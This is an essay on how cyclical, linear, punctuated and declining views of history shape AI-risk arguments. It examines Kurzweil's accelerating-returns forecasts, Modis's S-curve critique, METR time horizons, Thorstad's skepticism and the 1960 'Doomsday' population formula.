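# Cyclical and Linear Views of History in Arguments about AI Risk

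## Four views of history and where they enter an argument about AI

A view of history is an assumption about the overall shape of historical change. Some people think history progresses steadily, while others think it repeats in cycles, advances in a few large jumps, or declines. Philosophers and historians have debated these views for more than two thousand years, mostly in relation to constitutions, empires and religion. The same views now appear in arguments about artificial intelligence. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement warning that AI could cause human extinction, and many prominent researchers signed it. Other experts doubt that AI will transform society at all. Neither side has an earlier case of machines overtaking people to reason from. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, attribute much of the disagreement to beliefs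 about how technology and history develop, and much less to technical facts.

### The four views

On a cyclical view, rise, decline and renewal repeat. The Greek historian Polybius gave the classic political version in Book 6 of his *Histories*, in the second century BC. A strong man rules a primitive band, and his rule matures into kingship. Kingship decays into tyranny, nobles overthrow the tyrant and set up an aristocracy, and the aristocracy decays into an oligarchy. The people then take power and set up a democracy, which decays into mob rule, and the mob submits to a new master. Most of the decay happens because the founders' children or grandchildren do not remember what the founders suffered before the regime began. Polybius thought an observer might misjudge how long a state would take to go through the cycle, but would seldom mistake the stage it had reached.

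In *The Muqaddimah*, the North African historian Ibn Khaldun (1377) estimated that a dynasty lasts about three generations of forty years each, or 120 years, though it may last longer if nobody happens to attack it. His explanation is based on "group feeling", the solidarity that makes members of a tribe fight for one another. Conquest brings luxury, which softens the conquerors and costs money. The ruler then raises taxes, kills the relatives he has come to fear and relies on hired soldiers, until an outside group that still has its solidarity takes over and the cycle starts again.

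Augustine, the Christian bishop and philosopher, attacked the idea of cycles in the early fifth century. In the chapter of his *City of God* called *Of the Revolution of the Ages*, he disputed the view that everything recurs, so that the same Plato would teach the same pupils in the same school at Athens again and again. He replied that Christ died only once. He also argued that if a soul can ever escape misery for good, then something new has happened, and a philosopher who admits one new thing has no reason to deny that the world itself could be new. Augustine thought history had a direction, but he did not expect life on earth to keep improving. Nick Montfort dates that expectation to the eighteenth century in *The Questionable History of the Future*, published in The Paris Review.

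Linear progress is the view that history moves in one direction, towards more knowledge, wealth or freedom. The French mathematician Condorcet wrote in *Outlines of the Historical View of the Progress of the Human Mind* (1795) that progress may go faster or slower but "can never be retrograde". He knew that single nations had sunk back into ignorance or vanished under conquest, but he thought progress had continued from one nation to the next, and he credited alphabetical writing with securing it for ever. Polybius assumed that floods and famines had more than once destroyed most of mankind, with "all arts and crafts perishing at the same time", and would do so again. The two men therefore differ over whether knowledge survives a collapse.

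Condorcet also held that progress would continue only as long as no general overthrow of the globe took away humanity's faculties and resources, a condition his admirers tend to forget. So even this firm believer in progress left room for an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction, or a collapse or loss of control from which humanity never recovers. He expected such a catastrophe to come from the laws of the solar system rather than from an invention.

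On a punctuated view, a few great transitions separate long stable periods. The usual secular examples are the beginning of farming and the Industrial Revolution. The idea also has religious precedents. In *The Decline of the West*, Spengler (1918) described an old Persian and Jewish scheme of history as a static picture of two ages, with a single divine act as the turning point between them. In a modern version, the mathematician John von Neumann reportedly said in conversation that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as before. Fisher and Severini treat this remark as the traditional starting point of the belief in a technological "Singularity". The remark does not quite fit the punctuated view, because the break von Neumann described follows from a smooth acceleration.

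The remaining view is decline, in which a society is losing capacity, vitality or control, with no assured recovery. The Paris Review piece recounts how the early Greek poet Hesiod placed his contemporaries in a race of iron, at the bottom of a long descent. Spengler denied that "mankind" has any history. He saw instead a number of separate cultures, including the Classical, Western, Indian, Babylonian, Chinese, Egyptian, Arab and Mexican, each of which grows, ripens and dies like a plant. He believed the West had reached its last phase. His view is cyclical across cultures, but within any one culture it is a view of decline, because what the culture has made decays and, in his words, never returns.

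Mixed forms like this are common, and probably more plausible than the pure ones. Ibn Khaldun gave dynasties a lifespan of 120 years, but he also observed that crafts and refinement pass from one dynasty to the next, from the Persians to the Arabs and on to the Seljuk Turks. This is compatible with a political cycle around a rising trend in skill. A simple model shows why such a mixture is hard to recognize from within. Let the logarithm of a society's output at time *t* be *gt* + *a* sin(2π*t*/*T*), where *g* is the trend growth rate, *a* the size of the swing and *T* the length of the cycle. Output falls during the downswing only if 2π*a*/*T* is larger than *g*. If *T* is 120 years and output swings about 20% either side of the trend, the threshold is roughly 1% a year. If the trend grows faster than that, people living through the downswing see only slower growth, and can easily mistake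 a cyclical history for a linear one.

### Laws of history and evidence from history

Claiming that history obeys a law is very different from using past cases as evidence. Polybius called his cycle "the course appointed by nature", and Spengler opened his book by saying he would try to determine history in advance. Condorcet was more careful, arguing that since experience lets people foresee events with considerable probability even when they do not know the laws behind them, it was reasonable to try to sketch the future of mankind from its past, with some degree of truth.

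The philosopher Karl Popper spent much of his career attacking the stronger claim, which he called historicism: the belief that history develops by necessity, according to fixed principles, towards a determinate end. Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism*, compressed his main argument into five steps:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational or scientific methods how knowledge will grow.
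3. So nobody can predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical science of history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicists are aiming at something impossible.

In a 1957 preface, which the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes, he wrote that his earlier arguments had shown historicism to be a poor method but had not refuted it, and that this version did.

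Popper made two further arguments against historicism, both set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*. The first concerns astronomers, who predict eclipses centuries ahead by combining a conditional prediction (if the bodies are arranged like this, an eclipse follows) with the fact that the condition holds. Over long periods, this gives unconditional predictions only in a system that is isolated, stationary and repetitive. Human society is none of these, so the eclipse example that historicists like to cite doesn't support their predictions. The second argument is that historicists confuse trends with laws. A law holds everywhere, whereas a trend is a fact about one stretch of time and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change.

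Spengler and Popper both used a caterpillar to argue about predicting history. Spengler argued that nobody who watches a caterpillar grow day by day expects it to keep growing for years, so nobody should expect that of a civilization. Popper argued, in a passage Farnam Street quotes, that the most careful study of a single caterpillar would never reveal that it will become a butterfly. Both are right about caterpillars, because people know the limit on their growth from having seen many of them. They disagree about whether history offers many cases or one. Spengler thought he had at least eight, while Popper considered the development of human society a single, unrepeated process.

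Step two of Popper's argument applies especially strongly to AI, because the arrival of a powerful AI would itself be part of the growth of knowledge, and anyone who could say today exactly how to build one would be most of the way to having it. But a forecaster can estimate the rate of progress without predicting its content, just as an insurer can estimate next year's deaths without knowing who will die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper did not deny that trends exist or that observing them can be useful, and he did not object to conditional prediction as such. His objection therefore rules out prophecy but allows probability estimates, provided the forecaster names the conditions that keep the trend going.

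Two writers on the Singularity fall on either side of that limit. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge was more certain that it would arrive than of how it would come about, and he called the process unimportant. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, argued in 2009 that a comparable transformation was likely if current trends in technology continue and superintelligence turns out to be feasible. Fisher and Severini use the two to distinguish believing that such a change is inevitable from believing that it is probable. Popper's objection nearly defeats Vinge's position but barely weakens Bostrom's.

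Anyone who uses history as evidence, rather than as a source of laws, has to choose a reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate how likely a new case is. This choice can determine the answer before any evidence is considered. A crude rule that goes back to the mathematician Laplace says that after *n* cases in which something never happened, the chance of it happening in the next case is 1/(*n* + 2). Someone who classes AI as a "major invention" and counts a hundred earlier ones, none of which caused an existential catastrophe, gets about 1%. If they instead class it as a "great transition" and count only farming and industry, they get 25%. The 25% isn't worth taking seriously, because with only two cases it comes almost entirely from the rule. The 1% deserves some suspicion too, because humans can't record their own extinction, which makes a record without one weaker evidence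 than it looks.

### A risk argument in five premises

Two terms are common in arguments about AI risk. Fisher and Severini deliberately define artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely, as AI that can match or surpass human intelligence across a range of different tasks. An intelligence explosion is a feedback process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which are then better at designing their successors, so that AI capability far exceeds the human level in a short time.

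Writers on AI risk put the argument in many ways, but most versions contain something like these five premises:

1. **Timing.** Developers build AGI by some date, perhaps within a decade or two.
2. **Speed.** The transition from there to systems far beyond human ability is either fast, as in an intelligence explosion, or slow.
3. **Conflict.** The aims of those systems may conflict with human aims.
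4. **Correction.** Society fails to notice the conflict, or fails to fix it in time.
5. **Stakes.** What people would lose is very large, possibly the whole human future.

The conclusion is that AI carries a serious risk of existential catastrophe, and that people ought to make a large effort to reduce it.

Arguments about timing depend on a view of history. A forecaster who extends a trend assumes that it will continue, and a critic who points to earlier AI booms that faded assumes a cycle. This dependence shrinks as the predicted date approaches, because people can test existing systems and need to extrapolate less. Arguments about speed depend on history more heavily and for longer, because nobody has observed an intelligence explosion. The main question about one is whether big changes tend to arrive in jumps or spread gradually through an economy that resists them.

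The claim that societies can correct their mistakes is about people and institutions, and history offers plenty of evidence on both. Believers in steady progress can cite many dangerous technologies that societies learned to manage, while believers in decline will answer that those societies were in better condition than ours. Even the cyclical writers left room for repair. Polybius thought that Sparta had held off decay for an unusually long time by mixing kingship, aristocracy and democracy so that each checked the others.

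How bad a catastrophe would be depends on what the future would otherwise have held. On Condorcet's view, it would cut off an improvement that has no upper limit. If civilizations repeatedly collapse, the present high point was going to end anyway, so its loss matters less. This reasoning applies to the fall of a civilization but much less to extinction, because Polybius's cycle can restart only if there are survivors, from whom humanity grows back "as from seeds".

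Unlike the argument's other premises, conflict has almost nothing to do with the shape of history. Judging whether a system's aims clash with human aims depends on how developers train it and how it behaves in tests. In the passage quoted in The Paris Review, Machiavelli advised anyone who wanted to foresee the future to consult the past, because human beings always have the same passions and so produce the same results. That is a decent reason to study history before guessing how governments will respond to AI, but it doesn't help predict the aims of a machine, which need not share those passions. People do use historical analogies when arguing about this premise, especially conquest and colonization, but these mostly concern what a stronger party does to a weaker one after their aims have clashed. The nearest thing to relevant history is probably the record of engineers whose new designs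 failed in ways they had not foreseen, and that is true on any of the four views.

### The substitution test

The substitution test shows how much an argument depends on a view of history. Someone applying it finds the premise that rests on such a view, replaces it with a rival view, keeps everything else fixed, and sees whether the conclusion changes.

The numbers in this example are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose the chance of a conflict of aims, given AGI, is 30%, and society fails to correct a conflict half the time if the transition is fast. The chance of catastrophe by the chosen date is then the chance that AGI arrives, times 0.3, times the chance of failed correction averaged over fast and slow transitions. Someone with a punctuated view might give a 60% chance of arrival, an 80% chance of a fast transition, and only a 10% chance of failed correction if the transition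 is slow. The chance of catastrophe is then 0.6 × 0.3 × (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1), or 7.6%. The other rows swap in a rival view.

| View of history | AGI arrives by the date | Transition is fast | Correction fails if slow | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuated | 60% | 80% | 10% | 7.6% |
| Linear progress | 60% | 10% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Cyclical (the AI boom may collapse) | 30% | 80% | 10% | 3.8% |
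| Decline | 60% | 10% | 40% | 7.4% |

Replacing the punctuated view with linear progress cuts the risk by two thirds, to 2.5%. If the catastrophe is extinction, that is still 200 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, which is more than enough to support the conclusion that people should make a large effort. The risk in the cyclical row is also lower, but it covers only one date. If AI booms recur, the risk returns with the next one, so a cyclical premise about timing implies only that the danger is delayed.

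The rows for the punctuated view and for decline are almost equal, even though the first camp believes that a sudden break will overwhelm healthy institutions and the second believes that gradual change will overwhelm institutions that are already failing. The two camps could agree on the size of the risk and still disagree completely about whether to prepare for sudden change or repair the government.

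Some conclusions do reverse. The claim that researchers must solve the problem of conflicting aims before anyone builds AGI, because there will be no second try, follows from a sudden transition. With a slow one, small failures come before large ones and people can learn from them, so experience with deployed systems may be worth more than advance preparation. A threshold can also reverse a conclusion. A government that acts only on risks above 5% would act on the risks in two rows of the table and ignore those in the other two.

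Swapping one view of history for another leaves the 30% for conflict the same in every row, because none of the four views gives a reason to change it. Yet if that number were zero, every row would be zero. An argument can therefore pass the substitution test and still be wrong.

It is hard to keep "everything else fixed" because views of history combine several beliefs, and a person who changes their mind about speed will often change it about correction as well. The decline row differs from the punctuated row in two columns, so comparing them doesn't show how much each change affects the risk. The linear row differs from each of them in only one column. Moving from a fast transition to a slow one lowers the risk from 7.6% to 2.5%, and then weakening the institutions raises it to 7.4%. When a view affects several premises, it is safer to change them one at a time and then together.

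### Forecasters, skeptics and accelerationists

Three groups make most of the arguments. Forecasters put dates or probabilities on developments in AI. Some are specialists, and others are superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions in forecasting tournaments. Skeptics doubt that AI will soon transform society, or that it will cause an existential catastrophe. The first doubt is about timing and speed, the second is usually about conflict or correction, and many people hold only one of them. Accelerationists believe that AI development should go faster, or that nobody can slow it down. Many of them accept the most dramatic premises about timing and speed but reject the alarming ones about conflict, so their views are closer to those of the people they attack than to those of the skeptics.

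The labels describe positions, and one person can fit more than one or move between them. A superforecaster who puts the risk of extinction well below 1% is also a skeptic about catastrophe. Someone can accept the accelerationist premise that nobody can stop AI and still dread the result. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton worked on the breakthroughs behind the AI boom of the 2010s. In May 2023 he left Google after a decade there because of his fears about the technology, and he signed the extinction statement the same month.

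## Extending a steady trend: from Kurzweil's law to today's capability curves

Many forecasts of powerful AI extend a line on a graph. The forecaster measures something that has grown at a steady rate, assumes that the growth will continue, and reads off a date. This method rests on a view of history as linear progress, although the growth is usually exponential, meaning that the quantity rises by a constant percentage each year and has a constant doubling time. How much the forecaster assumes depends mostly on how far the line extends past the data. Some of these forecasts cover the next two years, while the most famous one starts at the Big Bang and ends with intelligence filling the universe.

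### Adams and the law of squares

Fisher and Severini trace the method back to the American historian Henry Adams, who proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904 after looking at how quickly coal output was doubling. He developed it further in a 1909 essay, which his brother published posthumously in Adams's *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma* (1919).

Adams believed that human thought passes through phases, much as ice turns to water and then to steam, and that each phase is far shorter than the last. He estimated that the power available to society had grown a thousandfold between 1800 and 1900, doubling every ten years. He tried to model this on a comet falling towards the sun, but the comet accelerated too slowly, so he borrowed a "law of squares" from electricity. Under this law, the length of each phase in years is the square root of the length of the one before it.

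Adams dated the Mechanical Phase, the age of Galileo and Newton, from 1600 to 1900. Squaring its 300 years gave him 90,000 years for the earlier Religious Phase. The square root of 300 gave about seventeen and a half years for an Electric Phase, ending in 1917. Another square root gave four years for an Ethereal Phase, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase lasted another hundred years, the limit would come in about 2025. He did not know what would follow. Society might settle into a very long stationary period, or people might gain control of cosmic forces, with consequences as surprising as water turning to vapour.

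The 2025 date has no predictive value, however uncanny it looks now, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. Three hundred years is also 3 centuries, and the square root of 3 centuries is 1.73 centuries, so the Electric Phase would last until 2073. If the calculation were done in months, it would end in 1905. Adams also invited physicists to assign new values if his did not fit the facts, so his law predicts very little.

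### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who later worked at Google, made a more careful case for extending a steady trend. He accepted that no single technology grows exponentially for ever. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as the method reaches its limits. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end this way by 2019. But he argued that when one method runs out, engineers move to another and begin a new S-curve from the level the old one reached. Computing had already gone through five methods: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits.

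Whether a chain of S-curves adds up to an exponential depends on how much each new method improves performance. Suppose every method improves it a thousandfold over twenty years. Three methods in a row then give a billionfold improvement in sixty years, and the smoothed curve doubles every two years. If every method instead adds the same *amount* as the last, the overall trend is a straight line. If the gains shrink, the chain forms one large S-curve. The law therefore assumes that every method will have a successor, that the successor will arrive on time, and that it will multiply performance by as much as its predecessor did.

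Kurzweil's evidence for this was four successful handovers from one computing technology to the next. Under Laplace's crude rule, described earlier, four successes out of four give a fifth about an 83% chance and three more in a row about a 63% chance. The record is decent evidence that the next handover will succeed, but rather weak evidence that handovers will keep succeeding for a century.

Kurzweil also offered a model of why growth should be exponential. He assumed that the computing power a fixed sum buys, *V*, is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers, *W*. He also assumed that better computers help people learn, so that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*, and therefore to itself, which makes its growth exponential. If spending on computing also rises exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising, which he called "double exponential" growth. The solution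 he printed grows more slowly than that, with *t*² in the exponent, but the formula he fitted to his data is a real double exponential. He plotted 49 machines from the twentieth century and found that computing power per dollar doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

The argument so far concerns one industry over one century. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) extends the same law to the whole history of the universe, which Kurzweil divides into six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. He argues that each epoch builds on the products of the last and so arrives faster. To support this, he plotted milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web, with each event's age on the horizontal axis and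 the time until the next event on the vertical. On logarithmic scales, the points lie close to a straight line.

The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), had already asked whether trends of this kind come from connecting an arbitrary selection of milestones. Kurzweil responded in the book by combining fifteen lists, including ones from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and still found a straight line. Combining lists reduces the effect of one author's quirks but doesn't remove a bias that all the lists share. A straight line appears whenever the gap between events is a fixed fraction of their distance from the present, and people who list important events nearly always list recent ones more densely. A chart-maker with the same habits in 1909 would have found history converging on 1909, as Adams more or less did.

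Kurzweil used the law to predict specific dates. He put the computing power of one human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and in 2001 he expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023 and the power of all human brains around 2049. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) gives his best-known forecasts: an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and by 2045 the Singularity, when people merge with machines and multiply their intelligence a billionfold. Kurzweil conceded that an exponential curve never reaches infinity or breaks. The Singularity is therefore a level he chose on a smooth curve, and choosing another level would change the date.

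Kurzweil's forecast for hardware was too high. A leading consumer graphics card on sale in 2023 cost about $1,600 and did roughly 10¹⁴ standard operations a second. That fell short of his forecast by a factor in the hundreds, or in the tens if one counts the low-precision arithmetic that AI systems use. His forecast for 2029 is holding up much better. But he derived it from a hardware curve that proved too steep, so if it comes true, it would be better evidence for his judgement than for his law.

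### Why an S-curve looks like an exponential

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, the physicist Theodore Modis (2012) rejected the basis of Kurzweil's law. He argued that nature contains no lasting exponentials, and that those that seem to exist are S-curves people have not yet recognized. Modis had a personal stake, since Kurzweil's book used 28 milestones that Modis had compiled.

The standard S-curve is the logistic. It grows in proportion both to what has already grown and to the room that is left:

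*x*(*t*) = *M* / (1 + exp(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀)))

Here *M* is the ceiling, *t*₀ the midpoint and *a* the steepness. Long before the midpoint, the 1 in the denominator is tiny next to the other term, and the formula reduces to an ordinary exponential:

*x*(*t*) = *M* exp(*a*(*t* − *t*₀))

Dividing the exponential by the logistic gives 1 + exp(*a*(*t* − *t*₀)), so the gap between them is very small at first and doubles as often as the exponential does. For a technology that at first doubles every year and has a ceiling of 100, the numbers are:

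| Years from midpoint | Exponential | S-curve | Exponential is higher by |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 2% |
| −4 | 6.3 | 5.9 | 6% |
| −2 | 25 | 20 | 25% |
| 0 | 100 | 50 | 100% |
| +2 | 400 | 80 | 400% |
| +4 | 1,600 | 94 | 1,600% |

Four years before the midpoint, ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. Eight years later the exponential forecast is seventeen times too high.

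Modis reckoned that most people would notice a 15% gap, which appears when the S-curve has reached 13% of its ceiling. He concluded that a trend just starting to transform society has about a sevenfold increase left, perhaps fourteenfold, far short of the millionfold increases a Singularity would take. The mathematics supports only the lower limit. If a curve still looks exponential, its ceiling is at least seven times the current level, but the data would look the same if it were a million times the current level. Modis got his upper limit from a separate assumption that nothing below about 10% of its final size can have a serious impact on society, by analogy with a small seedling that may not survive the rabbits. Computers are a counterexample, since they had changed banking, science and war by 1980, with almost all of their growth still to come.

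His fits show how hard it is to estimate a curve's ceiling from its early part. When he fitted world population from 1900 onwards, he got an S-curve that levels off this century. When he fitted the whole period since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1,750 billion people in 2700, give or take 75%.

Modis also made forecasts, several of which have proved too low. He wrote that internet use in the United States had already reached its ceiling at 72% of the population, that the European Union would not rise much above 67%, and that the rest of the world would go from 18% to a ceiling of 33% within ten years. Well over 90% of Americans now use the internet, as do more than two thirds of people worldwide. He also expected the number of transistors on a processor to grow at most eightfold. The latest chip he cited, from Intel, had about 3 billion, and by 2022 the best circuits had 114 billion.

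Modis expected, however, that after a decade or so of slow growth a new S-curve might begin, as poorer countries built the infrastructure for it. Kurzweil made the same move when he let a new technology take over from an exhausted one. Modis added that chains of S-curves also level off, inside a larger S-curve. Kurzweil had already conceded in 2001 that matter and energy set limits, but he put those limits a couple of centuries away. Both men could fit almost any data by adding another curve, so their disagreement is much less empirical than their graphs make it look.

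### Trends that have to last only a few years

Most current forecasts of AI extrapolate over much shorter periods. The best-known measure comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR researchers give models software tasks, find out how long skilled people take to do them, and calculate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which they call its time horizon. The METR researcher David Rein discussed the method in episode 47 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research, using the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. Leading models have since progressed to tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

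METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow about 3.3 times a year. It noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but it had only six data points. *METR Time Horizons* reports that an update with more models put the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. Going from 4 hours and 50 minutes to a 40-hour working week takes about three doublings, or 21 months at the slower rate and 11 at the faster. Reaching a 2,000-hour working year takes nearly nine doublings, or five years at the slower rate and two and a half at the faster.

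In 2001, Kurzweil used his formula to predict that one cent would buy the computing power of all human brains in 2059. For that to happen, computing per dollar would have to rise about 22 orders of magnitude from its level in 2000, or more than seventy doublings. His data for the entire twentieth century covered about 14 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who extends METR's trend by three doublings, by contrast, needs the causes of recent progress to hold for only another year or two. Those causes include more computing power, more money and better training methods, and anyone can check whether they are still in place.

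The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, the record score rose 14 points, from 144.6 in March 2025 to 158.6 in March 2026. The rise came in eight steps of less than three points each, and that regularity makes a short extrapolation tempting.

A more basic measure is pretraining loss, which tracks how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A loss of 0.69 per word means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely words. Under the usual scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces loss by less than the one before. A forecaster who extends this trend therefore also assumes that developers will keep multiplying their computing power.

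*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that none of the three measures has a natural scale. Going from a 50% to a 73% to an 88% chance of beating someone in a maths test counts as two equal steps in some statistical models, but nobody would call them equal gains in maths ability. Stretching the vertical axis can turn a steady line into an accelerating one. The essay also suggests that the 2024 speed-up may have appeared in both the time horizons and the Epoch index because of a shared flaw, in which case they don't confirm each other. The lack of a natural scale is a good objection to claims about the *shape* of progress. It is a weaker objection to a prediction that models will complete week-long tasks by a certain date, because stretching the axis doesn't change which tasks a model can complete.

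It is also unclear how long the acceleration will last. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* dated it to the arrival of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train these models more heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards success on set problems. One of Epoch AI's four measures, in which models get only five tries at submitting working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. A commenter on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argued in 2025 that developers were scaling up reinforcement learning until it caught up with the older kind of training, after which the trend would return to its former slope, less than a year ahead of schedule. On this account, reasoning models are one more S-curve on top of the last. The Epoch record rose as fast between August 2025 and March 2026 as it had in the months before, which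 counts against an early end to the boost but would fit just as well with a second temporary boost.

### Do ideas get harder to find?

The strongest general reason to expect trends to slow comes from economics. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without restocking it. The easy fish are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. The number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), whom Thorstad cites, found that Moore's law held between 1971 and 2014 only because the industry kept increasing its research as the productivity of that research fell by a factor of eighteen.

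This directly challenges Kurzweil's model, in which a unit of computing power always adds the same amount of knowledge. An eighteenfold fall over the roughly 21 doublings in that period means that each doubling took about 14% more research than the one before. The curve looked smooth because spending rose to match. Popper warned about trends of this kind, which last only as long as the conditions behind them.

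Thorstad doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, and in particular that growth could be sustained over the many orders of magnitude it would need. He grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may approach human intelligence. Besides the fishing problem, he gives four reasons for doubt. First, an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, not just a few suggestive considerations. Second, bottlenecks limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. Third, physics sets limits, and transistors are already only about ten atoms across. Fourth, exponential growth in computing has produced only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting. Thorstad notes that if intelligence had grown in line with hardware, computers would have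 become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

He challenged his opponents to name a measure of performance that does grow exponentially. METR's time horizon is a reasonable candidate. It measures tasks by how long they take humans, which is much closer to what an employer cares about than a chess rating is, and it has grown exponentially for years. A critic can still say that a task twice as long is not twice as hard, and that a long task made up of many small steps mostly tests whether a model can avoid mistakes.

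The main reply to the fishing argument is that AI can multiply the number of people fishing. Kurzweil made an early version of this reply in 2001, when he pointed to computers that help engineers design the next generation of computers. Thorstad answers that depletion comes from the problem, not the researcher, so artificial researchers will face it too. He is right, but the outcome still depends on whether the difficulty of the next improvement grows faster than the effort available to make it. If chips are any guide, a doubling in AI ability that adds more than 14% to the effective research effort makes the next doubling come sooner. If it adds less, progress slows down. If doublings keep coming sooner for long enough, growth becomes hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises with size. The figure for AI research could be very different from 14%.

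Bottlenecks matter here too, because AI researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and for companies to build data centres. But even if these delays limited research to a tenfold speedup, a decade of progress would fit into a year. For anyone worried about whether governments can keep up, that is nearly as bad as an explosion.

The measurements so far show little sign of a slowdown. Time horizons and the Epoch index both began rising faster in 2024, when the fishing argument alone would suggest slower gains. The Epoch record was still climbing steadily in March 2026.

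Neither measure, however, counts research effort. Developers were also adding computing power quickly over the same years, and Bloom and colleagues found that rapid progress in the chip industry likewise depended on rapidly rising spending. Showing that AI is outpacing the depletion of ideas would require measuring how much progress each unit of effort produces, with the work of AI systems counted separately from that of people. About two years of faster improvement is also weak evidence for growth over many orders of magnitude, the claim Thorstad set out to reject.

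### Removing the cosmic law

The substitution test here replaces the premise that progress has accelerated by law since the Big Bang with the ordinary view that trends continue until their causes run out. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a technological trend has a 10% chance of breaking in any given year, whereas under Kurzweil's law that chance would be zero. Starting from the end of 2026, the trend a forecast depends on would then have a 73% chance of lasting to 2029, a 14% chance of lasting to 2045, and a 3% chance of lasting to 2059.

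Without Kurzweil's law, the prediction of a Singularity in 2045 fails, or at least loses the certainty he attached to it, and the prediction that intelligence will fill the universe fails completely. The forecast of human-level AI by 2029 survives because people can now argue for it from test results, without mentioning cells or the Cambrian explosion. Forecasts that AI will complete week-long and perhaps year-long tasks within this decade also survive, and would do so even on Modis's view. By his reasoning, a curve that still looks exponential has at least a sevenfold increase ahead of it, and seven times the task horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 is 34 hours, most of a working week.

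In the five-premise argument about AI risk, then, the premise about timing needs no law of history, but the premise about speed needs evidence that a short trend can't supply. Until very recently, people did nearly all the research behind every curve in this section, so extending those curves shows how fast AI improves when humans are improving it. Whether it improves faster when AI systems take over the work depends on the returns to research effort, which a history of the universe doesn't help estimate.

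## Ten thousand years of growth: a rising curve or a few great jumps

Charts of computing power go back about a century, but estimates of world population and output go back ten thousand years or more. They show growth getting faster until around 1960, when it slowed. Some researchers read this record as a single curve that has been steepening since before the first cities. Others see long periods of steady growth separated by jumps, an economic version of the punctuated view. Writers in both camps have concluded that world economic growth could speed up enormously again, and many of them expect AI to be the cause, but they disagree about how suddenly it would happen.

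### A doomsday date that has passed

In November 1960, three researchers at the University of Illinois published a paper in the journal *Science* that gave an exact date for the human population to become infinite. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958, and found a very simple formula that typically came within about 7% of them:

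*N* = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / *τ*⁰·⁹⁹

Here *N* is the number of people alive and *τ* is the number of years left until late 2026 (2026.87, to be exact). Because the exponent is almost 1, the population doubles whenever the time left halves. For the start of each year below, the formula gives:

| Year | Formula | Actual population, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
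| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.2 billion |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion |
| 2025 | 96 billion | 8.2 billion |

The formula predicted population well for more than thirty years. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms) reports that in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday, the population was still ahead of the formula's schedule. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) also dates the formula's failure to the 1990s.

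That late success was mostly luck. Under the formula, the population's growth rate is 0.99/*τ*, which comes to 1.5% a year in 1960, 3% in 1994 and 53% at the start of 2025. The actual rate peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. So the population at first grew faster than the formula predicted and was about 13% above it by 1975, but the gap closed over the next twenty years. Anyone who had watched the growth rate instead of the total would have seen the curve fail by about 1980. For any forecast based on accelerating growth, the growth rate will likewise show a failure earlier than the total does.

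The exact day was a joke. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Von Foerster's paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the predicted date could fall as late as the middle of 2032. But even if the date moves to 2032 and the other constants stay the same, the formula gives about 25 billion people for 2025, which is far too high.

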